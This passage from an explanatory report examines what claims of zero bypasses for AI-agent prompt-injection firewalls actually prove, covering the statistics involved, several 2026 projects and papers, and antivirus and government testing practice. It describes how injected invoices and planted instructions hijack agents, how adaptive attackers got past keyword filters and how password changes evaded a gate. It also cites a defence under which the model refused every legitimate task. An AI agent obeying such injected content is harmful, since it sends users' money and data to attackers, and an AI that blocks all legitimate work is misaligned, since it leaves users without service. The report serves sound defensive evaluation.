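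A detector can reduce the number of attacks that reach such an agent. Suppose 1,000 hostile emails arrive in a year and the agent would obey 5% of them, causing 50 incidents. A detector that removes 80% of the emails would cut this to 10, if it caught the dangerous ones as often as the rest. An attacker who has adapted to the detector will get a larger share of emails past it, but most of the emails may be copies of old scams. Pirch and colleagues advise against relying only on defences aimed at the model, but consider them a valid additional layer.

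A detector may also catch deception that breaks no rule. A judge with access to earlier bills could flag the €140 invoice because the usual amount is €84. The firewall could then ask the customer to confirm that payment rather than every bill, which would reduce approval fatigue.

Where fixed rules already cover the harmful actions, a detector may add only delay. Hegelich and colleagues also tested their final set of rules with the small judge advising on every call and the rules making the decision. The combination blocked the same attacks as the rules alone and took as long as the judge.

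The guarantee depends on how the operator combines the detector with the permission policy. If the detector can only add restrictions, such as blocking an email or requiring a confirmation, its mistakes may delay tasks or make them fail, but the permission policy still applies. If a clean result lets a payment to a new account skip confirmation, an attacker who deceives the detector can get the money.

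## What does a count of zero bypasses prove statistically?

Suppose a vendor writes ten attacks for each of the 60 classes in a catalogue and runs all 600 against an agent behind its firewall. No attack achieves its goal, and the vendor advertises zero bypasses. The true bypass rate could be above zero, because a firewall that rarely fails can still pass 600 tests by luck.

The calculation is simplest if every attempt has the same probability p of getting through and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no other more or less likely. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p so large that a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

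p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 600 attempts, this is 0.498%. The approximation 3/n gives 0.5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

This figure is a one-sided 95% upper bound, which means that a firewall with a bypass rate above 0.5% would show no bypasses in fewer than one such test in 20. It isn't an estimate of the bypass rate, which may be zero, and it doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.5%. If 20 vendors each ran this test on a firewall that lets through 0.5% of attacks, about one of them would see no bypasses and could advertise a better result than the others, even though its firewall is no better.

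A count of zero also matters less than it seems to. One bypass in 600 attempts would raise the upper bound only to about 0.8%. Five bypasses in 6,000 attempts would give a bound of about 0.18%, so a product with five known bypasses can have better evidence than a product with none.

The formula assumes that nobody adjusted the firewall to pass these particular attacks. Hegelich and colleagues give a 95% interval of 97.2% to 100% for the share of attacks that their final rules block, but the interval doesn't apply to new attacks because they had extended the rules to pass the same test.

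Attacks that would have failed without the firewall provide no evidence about it. If only 17.6% of the vendor's 600 attacks would have worked on the unprotected agent, as in Chennabasappa and colleagues' AgentDojo test, only about 106 of them test the firewall. Zero bypasses in 106 attacks gives an upper bound of 2.8% on the share of otherwise successful attacks that get past the firewall.

### Ten versions of the same email

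The 600 attempts are unlikely to be independent. A tester who needs ten instances of a class may write one fraudulent invoice and reword it nine times. A firewall will probably block either all ten or none of them.

If the firewall always blocks either all ten instances of a class or none of them, the test contains only 60 independent results. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%, nearly ten times the original figure. Adding another hundred rewordings of each invoice wouldn't lower this bound.

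Most cases lie in between. Survey statisticians use a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the instances of a class are independent and 1 if they always share the same result. They divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of instances per class. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 600 attempts to an effective 109 and raise the bound to about 2.7%. This correction is rough, and ρ can't be estimated from a test with no bypasses, because all 600 results are the same whether or not the instances are related.

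Tests with some failures better show how much information repeated trials add. In Dorzhiev's robot experiment, each altered attack worked either nearly every time or never, so the 570 trials gave little more information about how the firewall handles new versions than 19 trials would have.

### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

An attacker can make many attempts, so a bypass can become likely even when the rate per attempt is low. If each attempt independently has probability p of bypassing the firewall, the probability of at least one bypass in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one bypass in 200 attempts is about 63%. The table also shows the chances at 4.9%, the bound for 60 independent results.

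| Attempts | Chance of a bypass at 0.5% each | Chance of a bypass at 4.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 60 | 26% | 95% |
| 200 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 600 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Both rates are upper bounds, so the true rates may be much lower. But even under the most favourable assumptions, zero bypasses in 600 attempts can't rule out a firewall that would very probably be bypassed at least once in the next 600.

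Real attackers' attempts aren't independent either, which can raise or lower the chance of a bypass. If the 200 attempts are 20 different invoices sent ten times each, and either all copies of an invoice get through or none do, the chance of at least one bypass falls from 63% to about 10%. The average number of bypasses is still one, because an invoice that gets through once gets through ten times. The chance also falls if the company blocks a sender after a few suspicious invoices, since most of the 200 then never arrive.

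The chance of a bypass rises if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Suppose the success rate starts at 0.5% per attempt, and the attacker improves the invoice enough to double that rate after every 50 attempts. The last 50 of 200 attempts then have a 4% chance each, and the chance of at least one bypass in all 200 is about 98%.

Software testers face the same problem with fuzzers, programs that search for faults by feeding automatically generated inputs to other software. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that revealed something new and generate variations of them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that this makes the probability of finding a specific error rise during the run. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that earlier research on this kind of fuzzing found that existing methods significantly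 underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs.

### Why more listed attacks don't help with unlisted ones

These bounds apply only to the population from which the tester drew the attacks. If the vendor's staff wrote the 600 instances from the catalogue's definitions, the population is the attacks those people would write from those definitions. That population contains no attacks from unlisted classes, so writing more instances would not extend the bounds to them.

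Let u be the share of attacks facing the agent that belong to no listed class. Let p_L be the bypass rate for listed attacks and p_U the rate for unlisted ones. The overall bypass rate is

(1 − u)p_L + u·p_U.

The test bounds only p_L. Suppose u is 10% and p_L is at its upper bound of 0.5%. The overall rate could then be anything from 0.45%, if the firewall stops every unlisted attack, to 10.45%, if it stops none. If the test had found no bypasses in 60,000 attempts instead of 600, the bound on p_L would fall to 0.005%, but the overall rate could still reach just over 10%.

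The vendor can't learn u from the 600 attempts. To estimate it, somebody has to collect attacks without choosing them from the catalogue.

### Estimating the share of classes nobody has seen

Suppose testers attack the agent with the firewall switched off, using any method they like, and succeed 200 times. They sort the successes into 40 classes, 12 of which contain only one attack. The Good-Turing estimate is that about 12/200, or 6%, of further successes from the same process would belong to new classes.

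If someone had seen 199 of the 200 attacks, the remaining attack's class would be new to them only if no other attack belonged to it. This is true of 12 of the 200 attacks, so a newly found attack should have about a 12 in 200 chance, or 6%, of being the first of its class.

If a vendor built a catalogue from those 40 classes, u would be about 6% for attacks from this team. For an existing catalogue, the testers could count how many of the 200 successes fit none of its entries. Neither figure measures how many of the unlisted attacks a firewall would stop.

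Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to software that is about to go on sale. They treat each tester's report as a random draw from the experiences of future users, and divide the number of defects reported exactly once by the number of reports. The result is conservative only on average, although they describe it as a conservative upper bound. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true probability averaged 7.7%. The estimate reached or exceeded the true probability in only 57% of runs, so a buyer who sees one test result can't count on it being an overestimate.

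The estimate can also be imprecise at this sample size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's expected squared error is at most about 0.62/n for n attacks, whatever the mix of classes. For 200 attacks, this allows a typical error of up to 5.6 percentage points, almost as large as the 6% estimate.

The result also depends on how finely the testers divide attacks into classes. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of how well benchmarks cover attacks on language models, describes its categories as design choices and warns that other divisions would change its coverage statistics. If the testers sorted their 200 attacks into OWASP's ten broad entries, there might be no entry with only one attack, and the estimated share of new classes would fall to zero. If they sorted the same 200 attacks by counting every differently worded email as a separate class,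 the estimate would be 100%.

The formula does not apply to the vendor's 600 attempts. The vendor chose to write ten instances of every class, so no class appears exactly once and the estimate is 0%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas require records of real encounters with defects, in which common defects appear more often than rare ones, and specifically exclude curated lists with one entry per defect.

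### Borrowing from ecology

Software testers also use the Good-Turing estimate when they have found no faults. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares testing a program to surveying a rainforest, where ecologists use the species they have seen once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. In one of his examples, a fuzzer ran for a day on a widely used image library and generated 124.8 million inputs without crashing it.

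Böhme counted each path through the program as a species, and counted crashing and non-crashing inputs as separate species. No input had crashed the program, so the first crash would be a new species. The next input therefore can't be more likely to cause a crash than to belong to a new species. The fuzzer had followed 95 paths exactly once, so the estimated probability of a new species was 95 divided by the 124.8 million inputs tested, or about eight in ten million.

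For the same run, the zero-failure formula gives a smaller upper bound on the crash rate, about two crashes per hundred million inputs. Böhme's estimate is more useful for showing how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach. Twelve hours earlier, a new input was about nine times as likely to follow a new path, so the second half of the day was worth the effort.

Both calculations assume that the fuzzer's way of sampling stays about the same throughout, but this fuzzer's changed. Böhme found that his estimates still became more accurate as the runs continued. In later work, however, he, Liyanage and Wüstholz treated the changing probabilities as a problem that needs new estimators.

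Running a fuzzer for longer won't reveal faults that depend on inputs it can't generate. If it produces only small files, it will never find a fault that only large files trigger. Böhme compares this to a net that can't trap species smaller than its mesh. Testers who write only English emails could likewise stop finding new attack classes and conclude that few remain, while attackers are hiding instructions in images.

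### Do near misses help?

A count of zero doesn't distinguish an attack that almost succeeded from one that had no chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this difference to predict rare failures from small tests. They studied harmful answers and actions by language models, not firewalls.

A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand runs will usually look safe when tested once. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each request, either by running it many times or by calculating the probability that the model produces particular words. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the formula for repeated attempts, with a separate probability for each one, gives the chance of at least one harmful answer as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

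Most of the danger usually lies in the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test may not include them. The team converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score tends to fall linearly as the score rises. The team fitted a line to the top ten scores in a small test and extended it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

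For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of tests, forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time.

A firewall vendor could try something similar if its classifier gives each input a score. If a few of the 600 blocked attacks scored close to the blocking threshold, a bypass in the next thousand is more likely than if all 600 were blocked by a wide margin. A fixed pattern rule has no margin to measure, because an input either matches it or doesn't.

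The method still depends on future requests coming from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. An adaptive attack can also succeed without near misses beforehand. In Deep and colleagues' tests, critical leaks followed many rounds of scores near zero.

### When the attacker chooses the class

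The 0.5% bound applies to the average bypass rate across 60 classes, weighted equally because the vendor ran ten instances of each. The bound still holds if some classes are harder to block than others, because unequal rates with the same average make zero bypasses less likely. But an attacker has no reason to divide attacks equally between classes.

The vendor ran only ten tests in each class, so the upper bound on the bypass rate for any single class is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Suppose the firewall blocks everything in 59 classes but lets through 26% of the attacks in the last one. Its average bypass rate is 0.43%, and it has about a one in 20 chance of passing all 600 tests. An attacker who picks classes at random will rarely succeed, but one who has found the weak class, perhaps by practising on a copy of the firewall, has a better than even chance of succeeding within three independent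 attempts.

Lowering the bound to 0.5% for every class would take about 600 independent attempts per class, or 36,000 altogether. If the ten instances in each class are rewordings of one email, the vendor has only one independent result per class, and the bound for any one class is 95%.

The thief can also choose a class outside the catalogue, and the 600 attempts give no bound for those classes. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't give one either, because it assumes that later attacks come from the same process as earlier ones. Even if 6% of the testers' next successes would belong to new classes, the share could be far higher for someone who reads the published catalogue and avoids everything in it.

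From the 600 attempts, the vendor can therefore claim at most, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.5% of further attempts like these would bypass the same version of the firewall on the same agent. This claim holds if the vendor drew the ten instances of each class independently and at random from a defined source of attacks that nobody had used to build the firewall. The further attempts must also be drawn in the same way from that source, in equal numbers from the same 60 classes.

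## What should a reader check in a published claim of zero bypasses?

Few vendors publish enough to show that they drew their attacks at random or hid them from the firewall's builders. A reader can still learn a good deal from the project page or paper behind a claim, often a few paragraphs below the headline figure. The examples here come from two open-source projects and four papers, all from 2026. Each includes facts that limit what its best result shows, so an outsider can check the result.

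### Who wrote the tests, and how many were there?

mvar-security's *ClawZero* is the project page of a firewall that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. In July 2026, the page for version 0.4.0 advertised a "50/50 deterministic block rate in the validation corpus across 9 attack categories". Even if the 50 attacks were a random sample, the formula in the previous section would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the bypass rate. An even split would put five or six attacks in each category, and the bound for any one category would then be about 39% to 45%.

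"Deterministic" means the firewall always makes the same decision about the same input. Anyone can therefore reproduce the result, but rerunning the same 50 attacks would provide no further evidence about any other attack.

The developers include the attacks with the product, so a buyer can confirm the count with one command. They can also run it themselves before each release and fix whatever fails. Software engineers call this a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. A released version should pass it however many other attacks get past the product. The reported result for mvar-security 0.2.1 was also 50 out of 50.

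The page gives no false positive rate. One would be useful because all three policy profiles in its table of settings block shell commands and access to credentials, and the rule on shell commands could stop a programmer's agent from doing ordinary work. mvar-security also says that the demonstration runs in a test harness and a simulation, and that "Real multi-turn agent testing is next".

The page for *Aigis*, another open-source firewall, shows how the choice of tests can change the headline detection rate. For version 1.1.0, dated 15 May 2026, it claimed 100% detection on "paper-grounded categories (76/76)". Just below, it gave the overall result of 144 out of 154 attacks (93.5%). All ten misses were in five categories that the developers call "alignment-frontier", such as tampering with audit logs and gaming evaluations. Aigis detected 25 of the 35 attacks in those categories (71%).

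The developers based their detectors on published attack papers, and the 76 tests also cover categories taken from papers, so a perfect score mainly shows that the detectors work on the kinds of attack they were written for. The 71% may be a better guide to attacks the developers haven't yet learned to handle, though 35 is a small sample. A reader can't work out which tests make up the 76, because the published results by category include only 105 of the 154 attacks.

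Aigis also raised no false alarms on 26 harmless inputs, which puts the upper bound on its false positive rate at about 11%. A rate that high would be a serious problem for an agent, because twenty harmless inputs in a row would all pass only about one time in ten.

A reader should also check which version of the software a claim describes. The May figure of 76 out of 76 for *Aigis* applies to an older version. By version 2.0.1, released on 24 August 2026, *Aigis* no longer had that figure in its headline. It explained instead that the shipped rules list what to block, so "an operation no rule covers proceeds" unless the operator changes the default. A buyer can learn more about unlisted attacks from this explanation than from the earlier score.

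### Did the builders change the rules after seeing the tests?

Aigis can attack itself and write a rule for each bypass it finds. In the example on its May page, the first round finds three bypasses, the second finds one and the third finds none. The third round's result covers only attacks that Aigis's own generator can produce. The developers acknowledge that "A determined, skilled attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually find bypasses".

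*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a similar process in more detail. Its firewall, OpenParallax, uses fixed rules, a classifier and a language-model judge, and can refer some actions to a person. Fokou tested it with 280 harmful tool calls and 50 legitimate ones. Early tests showed that the rules didn't protect certain password files, system files and the agent's own files. Fokou added rules for these gaps and 17 patterns for dangerous shell commands before obtaining the results below.

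| Setting | Attacks blocked, of 280 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 (98.9%) | 0 |
| Maximum security | 280 (100%) | 18 (36%) |

Fokou describes this kind of refinement as the normal lifecycle of a security policy. It is a sensible way to run a firewall, but it makes the 280 cases a weaker test of the final version, the same problem that affected Hegelich and colleagues' final rules. A reader would learn more from the first version's score, or from testing the last version on a new set of attacks.

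The table also shows that the firewall blocked more than a third of legitimate work when it got the perfect score. In the default setting, the classifier skips seven types of action, including writing files and sending email, because it had flagged so many legitimate ones. Fokou thinks the classifier, which had learned from examples of prompt injection text, mistook ordinary file contents and emails for attacks. The perfect score came from turning it on for every action, which stopped the last three attacks.

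No setting blocked 100% of attacks with zero false positives. The paper's abstract reports the 100% block rate but not the 36% false positive rate, so someone who reads only the abstract could assume that maximum security has no downside. The exact counts could also vary a little from run to run, because the judge caused four of the 18 false positives and Fokou warns that its decisions aren't fully repeatable.

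### Would the attacks have worked without the firewall?

Fokou first tried the attacks on complete agents. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, refused every attack with the firewall switched off, so a test on those agents would have produced zero bypasses with any firewall or without one.

To get around this, Fokou sent the harmful tool calls straight to the firewall, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. This is a fair way to test the firewall by itself, because every attack reaches it. But the 100% attack success rate without the firewall is an assumption of the test, so a company using one of those three models shouldn't expect its attack success rate to fall from 100% to 1.1%.

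Kodathala (2026) had the same difficulty in *AIAUTHZ* with a firewall that runs on a separate machine and lets an agent pay only known accounts. The test used AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 task-attack pairs per condition.

| Agent's model | Firewall | Attack success | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
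| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The model already resisted the attack without the firewall, so the attack success rate was zero and the firewall couldn't improve it. The firewall did lower benign utility, which Kodathala attributes to one legitimate first payment to a new payee. If one payment caused the drop, the test can have included only a few different tasks. Kodathala calls the firewall "a net utility cost on this suite" for such a model.

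The firewall also blocked seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker, including two password changes. These blocks show that the firewall was active, but not that seven attacks would have succeeded without it, since none succeeded against the unprotected agents. Kodathala points out that any fixed policy with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls.

In the Fable 5 rows, the agent completed none of its tasks under attack, with or without the firewall. An attack success rate measures only how often the attacker achieves the goal that the testers assigned, so it can be zero even when every attack stops the agent from doing its work, such as paying a customer's electricity bill.

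A firewall may also record zero bypasses because the agents rarely attempt anything forbidden. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) examined whether a page of written rules restrains coding agents. Three agents worked on small programming tasks that tempted them to misuse a simulated online service. A gate in front of the service blocked requests on a fixed list. In 90 steps with the gate in place, no forbidden request reached the service.

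The agents sent a forbidden request in only five of the 90 steps, all involving OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Zero failures in five tests gives an upper bound of 45% on the gate's failure rate. The bound would be 3.3% if each of the 90 steps were a separate test of the gate. The other two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, sent no forbidden requests in 60 steps. In six of the 90 steps, the gate removed a planted instruction before the agent could read it.

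Dhuri had planned to run the same conditions without the gate, but a script error prevented those runs. The nearest comparison is a set of 45 runs with no gate and a neutral text in place of the rules. A forbidden request reached the service in seven of them, and the service refused three of those. Dhuri discloses the error and reports attempts separately from successes, so a reader can see how few forbidden requests the gate had to block.

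The gate is probably far more reliable than 45% suggests, because it compares each request with a short, fixed list. That design, rather than the count of zero bypasses, is the evidence for its reliability. Dhuri adds that the gate gives no protection at boundaries a team can't list in advance.

### Where does the zero come from?

Some tests find zero bypasses because the firewall forbids a tool that every attack needs. In one experiment, Kodathala gave eight attack scenarios to 15 models, one of which completed only four. By the published counts, the models attempted the dangerous tool call in 44 of 116 cases, and the firewall blocked all 44. Every scenario required a tool reserved for the agent's owner, and the firewall had identified the requester as someone else.

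This zero would also hold for an unlisted attack if it came from a non-owner and needed one of those tools. But the 15 models don't provide 15 separate confirmations, because the firewall applies the same rule whichever model makes the call. Kodathala accepts that a policy will obviously deny a tool it forbids, and presents the result as evidence that the protection doesn't vary with the model.

In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) studied how two sets of defences can both reach zero bypasses for different reasons. Yin built a small agent that could transfer money, send email, delete files and post comments, with DeepSeek's chat model making the decisions. An attack counted as successful only if it changed something, such as the record of transfers. Yin tested the agent on 30 hostile scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack, and 20 legitimate tasks.

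One set of defences restricted actions. A confirmation gate blocked any high-risk call unless the platform had recorded an approval, and a parameter check accepted only permitted recipients and values. The other set, meant to represent what developers usually try first, combined a keyword filter with an instruction telling the model to ignore commands in outside content and take no high-risk action without an explicit request.

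| Defence | Attack success | Attacks that led the model to propose a high-risk call | Legitimate tasks completed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 49.2% | 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 49.7% | 20 |
| Parameter check | 6.7% | 49.4% | 20 |
| Both of these | 0% | 49.7% | 20 |
| Added instruction | 0% | 21.9% | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 49.2% | 20 |
| Both of these | 0% | 23.3% | 0 |

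With the gate in place, the attacks still fooled the model about half the time, but they failed because the model couldn't write to the platform's record of approvals. With the added instruction, the model often proposed the harmful call but left out details it needed to work. The model also completed none of the legitimate tasks. A buyer who saw only the attack success rates would have no reason to prefer the gate or the instruction.

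The 20 out of 20 result may somewhat overstate how well the gate works. Legitimate high-risk actions could pass only if the platform held approvals for them, and in a company someone would have to give those approvals. The test doesn't measure how long that takes or how often people approve the wrong action.

Yin then let an attacker use the reason for each refusal to rewrite blocked attacks over seven rounds. The share of 30 cases in which an attack had succeeded rose from 20.0% to 83.3% with the keyword filter and from 6.7% to 30.0% with the parameter check. It stayed at zero with both the confirmation gate and the added instruction, so even this adaptive test showed no difference between them. Yin predicts that a stronger attack will defeat the instruction but not the gate. The prediction is plausible, but Yin's further attempts to defeat the instruction failed, so it remains unproven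 on this agent.

Both sets of defences had zero bypasses in the first test, but neither did when Yin ran 576 attack cases against each on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against the unprotected agent, 0.5% with the gate and parameter check (three successes), and 1.9% with the usual defences (11 successes). The difference between the two sets of defences could be due to chance. The usual defences also had no measurable effect on the number of banking tasks completed, so both their zero bypasses and their failure on all 20 legitimate tasks were specific to the first test.

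The three attacks that passed the gate all changed the user's password. The gate treated a password change as high-risk, but its rule compared the recipient with a list, and a password change has no recipient. Yin found a similar gap in email. The rule used a field called "recipient", but the benchmark's email tool called it "recipients", so the gate never checked email addresses. None of the reported successful attacks came from this gap. On AgentDojo's travel, office and Slack tasks, the gate and parameter check made no significant difference.

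These gaps limit Yin's claim that the gate's zero bypasses are structural. The gate works however the attacker words the attack, but only for tools and fields that its rules cover, and Yin missed two.

Scoring errors can also produce a false zero. Yin found that AgentDojo's official checks missed 11 attacks that had redirected payments to the attacker's account. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found benchmark faults with the opposite effect, which made attacks look more successful than they were.

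Yin, the paper's only author, built the agent and the defences and wrote eight of the 12 attack versions. Most of the results come from one model, although Llama 3.1 8B produced the same pattern of zeros and completed tasks. The paper also sorts 22 defences by the source of their decisions, but only language models from a single family checked that classification. This weakens the classification more than it weakens the attack results. Two results with no successful attacks, one with 20 completed tasks and the other with none, are enough to support the central point that a buyer can't judge whether a firewall is usable from the attack success rate alone. Such a small study can't show how often commercial products have no successful attacks but are unusable.

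### A checklist and a model claim

- Which version of the firewall did the testers use, in which settings, and when?
- Who wrote the attacks, and did anyone change the firewall after seeing them?
- How many different attacks were there in each class, leaving out rewordings and repeats?
- Does the headline cover all the tests or only some categories?
- How many attacks succeeded without the firewall, and how many reached it?
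- What were the false positive rate and benign utility in the settings that produced the zero?
- What stopped the attacks, and would it still do so with a different model?
- Could the attacker revise failed attacks, and how many times?
- How did the testers decide that an attack had failed?

The vendor in the previous section, with no bypasses in 600 attempts, could answer most of these questions in a short paragraph. With invented figures for the missing results, it might read:

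> In September 2026, the vendor's staff ran 600 attacks, ten from each of 60 listed classes, against version 2.3 of the firewall in its default settings. They did not change the firewall after seeing the attacks. They checked the agent's payments, messages and files and found that 240 attacks succeeded without the firewall and none did with it. In the same settings, the firewall blocked 12 of 1,000 legitimate tool calls. The agent completed 74 of 100 ordinary tasks with the firewall and 76 without it. All tests used one agent and one model. The staff did not adapt the attacks to the firewall or test any from outside the 60 classes.

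This wording leaves out the 0.5% upper bound, because the staff didn't draw the attacks at random.

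## What independent testing would support a claim about unknown attacks?

The model claim above covers only the 60 listed classes. To claim anything about other attacks, the vendor needs results on attacks that its staff neither wrote nor saw before finishing the firewall. Antivirus companies have faced the same demand for decades, because customers expect protection from malware that nobody has written yet. Testing laboratories found a simple way to measure that protection.

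### Freezing the product

To test a product against unknown malware, a laboratory can stop updating it on a set date and run it against malware that first appears afterwards. *VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) describes how the testing organisation Virus Bulletin added a test of this kind to its reviews. Until then, it had finalised its set of test files a few days before vendors submitted their products, so vendors had time to make sure they detected every file. The new test used malware first seen in each of the three weeks before the submission deadline and in the week after it. The first three sets measured how quickly vendors reacted to new malware, and the last measured how well their products detected malware that vendors had no chance to react to.

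AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) reports a later test of the same kind. The laboratory froze 12 products on 3 March 2015 and ran them offline against 1,463 malware samples that appeared shortly afterwards. The table shows five of the products. The false alarms come from a separate test on harmless files.

| Product | Blocked | Left to the user | Computer compromised | Protection rate | False alarms |
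|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 1,448 | 0 | 15 | 99% | 9 |
| ESET | 1,253 | 0 | 210 | 86% | 1 |
| Emsisoft | 777 | 667 | 19 | 76% | 16 |
| Avast | 985 | 0 | 478 | 67% | 77 |
| ThreatTrack | 682 | 0 | 781 | 47% | 50 |

Emsisoft's protection rate depends on how user prompts are scored. The product asked the user what to do about 667 samples, and AV-Comparatives gave it half credit for each. The rate would have been 99% if users always answered correctly and 53% if they never did. Agent firewalls that ask a person to approve a payment raise the same problem, so testers should report those cases separately.

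Only a held-out class of attacks tests the firewall on a new kind of attack. A freeze date guarantees that the vendor hasn't seen the individual attacks, but a fraudulent invoice written after the freeze can be an old one with new wording. Similarly, Bitdefender's 99% doesn't mean that it would stop 99% of new kinds of malware, because AV-Comparatives chose samples that were spreading widely, and a new file can belong to an old family.

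Both laboratories seem to have stopped running the test. The latest one in AV-Comparatives' list, *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*, is from 2015. Virus Bulletin retired its version in a revision of its *VB100 methodology* because testing products without internet access had become less relevant. The same revision let products miss up to 0.5% of samples and still earn a certificate, when previously they had to detect every one.

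Cutting off the internet works even less well for testing agent firewalls that run on the vendor's own servers. A tester can't freeze such a service from outside, so the vendor has to keep an unchanged copy running and let someone verify that it hasn't changed.

### Rules for testers

Vendors and laboratories wrote common testing rules through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit body. Under AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), a tester must send its test plan to the vendors at least five business days before starting. The standard promotes disclosure of conflicts of interest, where the samples came from and who had access to them beforehand. It also defines a "golden sample" as a product version that a vendor builds to do well in a test and doesn't give to ordinary customers.

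A laboratory can test a product under these rules even if the vendor declines to take part formally. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), which covers a test of business antivirus products, lists two vendors as participants and six as merely "included". AV-Comparatives, by contrast, let vendors decide whether to enter its frozen test. If vendors enter only when they expect to do well, the published results make the whole market look better than it is.

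AMTSO's *Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018) treats payments from vendors to testers as normal but encourages testers to disclose significant ones. Compliance with the standard concerns how a test is conducted, and AMTSO expressly doesn't guarantee that the results are accurate.

These rules suit agent firewalls well, except that a test of unknown attacks has to keep the attack classes secret. It can still announce its dates, scoring and budget in advance.

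### MITRE's open-book evaluations

MITRE's ATT&CK evaluations test products that detect intruders on company computers. MITRE imitates a particular threat and tells vendors beforehand which one. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) likens this to an open-book exam. In the 2024 round, according to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, vendors also had a day after the first detection tests to change their settings and try again. Testing this way helps engineers improve a product, but it can't show how the product handles an attack the vendor wasn't expecting.

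MITRE doesn't rank the vendors, so they choose which figures to advertise. After the 2023 round, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%. Techzine explains that the vendors counted results differently. CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted some attack steps as detected even though the product had recorded them without raising an alert.

A perfect score isn't always desirable either. Forrester points out that some ATT&CK techniques, such as opening a command shell, are also part of everyday work. In 2024, MITRE added harmless background activity to its tests and counted false positives, partly to discourage vendors from raising an alert about everything. Techzine reports that some vendors still used settings that no real security team could have worked with, because they raised alerts about harmless activity.

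The number of participants in MITRE's ATT&CK Enterprise evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 11 in 2025. About two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack in 2024, but the average in 2025 was close to 100%. Techzine attributes the rise largely to weaker participants leaving, so it is poor evidence that products improved. Some stronger participants also withdrew, namely Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that they cited the resources the program required.

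### Government tests and public competitions

New attacks can reveal weaknesses in an agent that known attacks miss. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, showed this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. CAISI staff used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent that ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then wrote new attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other office tasks, which they had held back when writing the attacks.

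The team tested the attack on tasks it had not used to develop it, which ruled out the possibility that the attack worked only on the development tasks. The new attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments. But the team wrote them for this particular model, so the increase combines the effects of novelty and adaptation to the model. The agent also had no separate firewall, so the 81% figure can't be used to estimate how well one would perform.

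CAISI also repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The rate reached only 80%, which means some goals remained difficult despite repeated attempts. Testers should therefore report results for each goal separately, especially since sending a harmless email to a stranger matters far less than stealing a user's files.

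Competitions can involve many more attackers. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a month-long contest with the UK institute in which people tried 1.8 million times to make agents misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times. The agents ran on 22 models, and the success rate per conversation ranged from 1.47% for the most resistant model to 6.49% for the least resistant.

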